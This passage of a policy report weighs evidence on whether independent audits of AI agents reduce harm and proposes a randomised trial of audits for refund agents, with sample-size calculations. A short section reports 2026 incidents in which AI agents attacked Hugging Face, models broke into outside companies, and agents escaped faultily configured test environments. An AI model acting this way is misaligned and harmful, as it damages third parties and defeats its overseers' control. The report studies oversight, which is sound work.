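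We can't tell from the review what share of audits work, because law firms and consultants rarely publish what they do for paying clients. Their private audits may have led to repairs that outsiders don't know about. Academic audits may take years to have an effect. Birhane and colleagues found the clearest changes after audits that publicly named a company and attracted reporters, activists or regulators, but changes that follow publicity are also the easiest to see.

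Reporters would probably not cover a public audit of the shop's refund agent, so the audit would put little pressure on the shop to fix faults that cost only its customers money.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that screen job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results.

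In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these summaries on 391 employers' websites. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and, for 13, the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

The others didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and the employer judges whether it does. An employer that decides its tool is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, interprets the law narrowly, or ignores it.

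The city did little to check whether companies complied with the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the responsible city department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases.

The law requires an audit and a published summary, but it sets no limit on bias and doesn't oblige anyone to fix the tool. Of the four steps by which an audit reduces harm, the law covers only finding and reporting problems, and there is no sign that most employers have taken even the first step.

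A law on AI agents could fail for the same reasons. If it applied only to agents that act "without meaningful human review", the shop could point to its approval step and declare itself exempt, even though its employees approved 17 of 20 unjustified requests. Lawmakers could avoid this by using a criterion outsiders can check, such as whether the agent has access to a payment tool. They could also require operators that declare themselves exempt to file a short explanation.

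### Inspections in other industries

The best evidence that inspections can reduce harm comes from Californian workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that the state's safety agency randomly selected and inspected with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

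The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections harmed employment or sales. It used injury claims from workers' compensation insurance, so the results didn't depend on the safety records that inspectors had just told employers to improve.

A fall of 9.4% is valuable, but it is a tenth of what Acharya's simulation gives for a high maturity level. The inspectors who achieved it also had much more power than a hired auditor. The employer didn't choose or pay them, and they could order it to remove a hazard and fine it if it didn't. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit inspectors without those powers would have achieved. In the Gujarat experiment, too, pollution fell mainly at the plants with the most to fear from the regulator.

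For computer security, the evidence is more mixed. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied American hospitals that formally declared they had met federal standards for electronic health records, which include some security measures. They compared these hospitals with similar ones that had not. The declaring hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell, and the study found no link between declaring and deliberate breaches by staff.

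The hospitals chose whether and when to make the declaration, so the comparison is weaker than the Californian one. The early rise in accidental breaches might mean that new systems confused staff or that hospitals had become better at noticing mistakes.

Improvements can also be temporary. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. An operator could similarly assign extra staff to approve refunds during an audit and reassign them afterwards. Unannounced checks make such temporary changes harder. Raji and colleagues also cite research on nursing homes in which unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, although announced ones could be better for understanding how the organisation works.

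Another of their examples shows how paperwork can take time away from repairs. Notices about restaurants' compliance with hygiene rules were a poor guide to how safe the food was. Inspectors then spent a lot of time settling arguments about the notices, time they could have spent on hazards.

The combination of an outside check and a duty to repair is the part of this most likely to carry over to AI agents. In some ways, repairs should be easier for agents. An engineer can protect every later order by correcting the shop's payment rule once, whereas a factory may have to fit a guard to each machine. But the next software release can undo that correction, so the agent needs retesting more often than a machine whose guard stays in place.

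The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Workplace injuries have familiar causes that inspectors have dealt with for decades. Auditors of AI agents are still working out what to look for, so their first audits may prevent fewer incidents. But if many agents have simple faults that nobody has looked for, early audits could prevent more.

### Incidents at companies that outsiders had tested

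In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies. Outside evaluators had tested models from both developers, but the incidents are weak evidence about whether outside testing works.

Suppose five developers each have a 40% chance of a serious incident in a year without an audit and a 20% chance with one. Audits would then prevent half of all incidents, but the chance of at least one incident among the five would only fall from 92% to 67%. Someone who learned only that an incident had happened could hardly tell whether the developers had been audited.

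The tests also had a limited scope. Many outside evaluations measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards work before release. Whether an agent can break out of a test environment also depends on the environment's configuration, which an evaluator may never have examined. In some of the 2026 cases, the faulty configuration was in an outside test, so those cases provide little evidence about whether reviewing a developer's controls prevents incidents.

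Comparing incidents at tested and untested developers wouldn't be a very good way to measure whether audits help. The developers that get the most outside attention also build the most capable models, which can do the most damage when something goes wrong. They may also find and disclose more of their incidents, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records. Both differences would make audits look harmful even if they helped.

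Supporters of audits face the same problem when they cite faults that government testers found before release. Developers repaired those faults, but nobody knows how many incidents the faults would have caused.

### A trial that could settle it

A randomised trial could give a much clearer answer. Researchers would recruit operators with similar agents, such as online shops whose agents pay refunds, and randomly choose half to be audited at the start. The other half would be audited a year later. During that first year, researchers could compare the audited shops with those still waiting. If a model provider released an update in March that made every agent worse, it would affect both groups, so the comparison would still be fair.

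The trial would need to keep several jobs apart:

- **Audits.** As in Gujarat, the organisers assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund.
- **Repairs.** A different team retests every reported fault after three months, using new cases. A shop's statement that it has fixed something doesn't count.
- **Incidents.** A third team looks for wrong payments and wrongly refused claims in a random sample from each shop's records, without knowing which shops have had their audit. It also contacts a random sample of customers.

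The third team can't rely on complaints alone, because a shop whose customers rarely complain could look safer than it is. Raji and colleagues report that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But they also cite research in which people in poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain to the city about the state of their streets.

To measure the effect on repairs, the retesting team would also run the same test claims at every shop at the start and again later. Waiting shops wouldn't see their results until their own audit. The effect of the audit would be the difference between the two groups in the share of faults repaired. If audited shops repaired 50% of their faults and waiting shops repaired 20% anyway, about 36 faults in each group would be enough to detect the difference, provided each came from a different shop. The organisers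 would have to warn a waiting shop at once about any fault that could seriously hurt someone, even though this would make the audits look slightly less effective than they are.

Detecting a change in serious incidents takes far more data. The usual unit is the *agent-year*, one agent running for one year. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*), each group needs roughly

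n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

agent-years, where r₁ and r₂ are the incident rates without and with the audit. If audits reduce incidents from 10 to 7 per 100 agent-years, this is 7.84 × 0.17 / 0.0009, or about 1,480 agent-years. Smaller effects need many more.

| Fall in incidents per 100 agent-years | Reduction | Agent-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 7 | 30% | About 1,480 |
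| From 10 to 8.5 | 15% | About 6,450 |
| From 10 to 9.06, the same proportion as in the workplace study | 9.4% | About 16,900 |

With ten agents at each operator, the trial in the first row needs 148 operators in each group for a year. It would actually need more, because agents at the same operator share staff, software and mistakes, so ten agents at one operator provide less information than ten agents at ten operators. A correlation of just 0.05 between agents at the same operator would raise the number to about 215. A large marketplace or an insurer could run a trial of this size. But if audits of agents work only as well as workplace inspections, the trial would probably fail to detect the effect, and readers might wrongly conclude that audits don't work.

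Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting a more common kind of harm. Suppose 2% of refund decisions are wrong and audits reduce this to 1.4%. If the decisions were independent, about 7,300 decisions from each group would be enough to detect the difference. But decisions at the same shop tend to resemble each other, so a realistic plan might be 100 decisions from each of about 220 shops in each group. The trial would need at least as many shops as before, but it could take three months instead of a year. However, fewer wrong refunds might not mean fewer serious incidents, such as an agent exposing customers' addresses.

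The researchers should measure total losses as well as the rate of mistakes, because a shop may widen its agent's permissions after a good report. Shops should remain free to change permissions during the trial, and the researchers should record each change.

Some shops would also prepare for an audit they knew was coming. If the waiting shops fixed problems with their agents in advance, the two groups would look more alike, and the audits would seem less useful than they are. Keeping the dates secret would reduce this problem, but shops would still know that an auditor would come eventually. To measure the effect of that knowledge, the organisers would need a third group of shops that don't expect an audit.

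A larger trial could also separate the effect of the audit from the effect of the repairs. One group would get only a report, and another would also get deadlines and a retest that it must pass before its agent may go on paying refunds. This comparison would be the most useful for anyone designing a law or a certificate, because it would show whether to spend money on better audits or on making sure that somebody acts on them. The difference between these two groups would probably be smaller than the difference between an audit and none. If it were half as large, each group would need about four times as many agent-years, going by the table.
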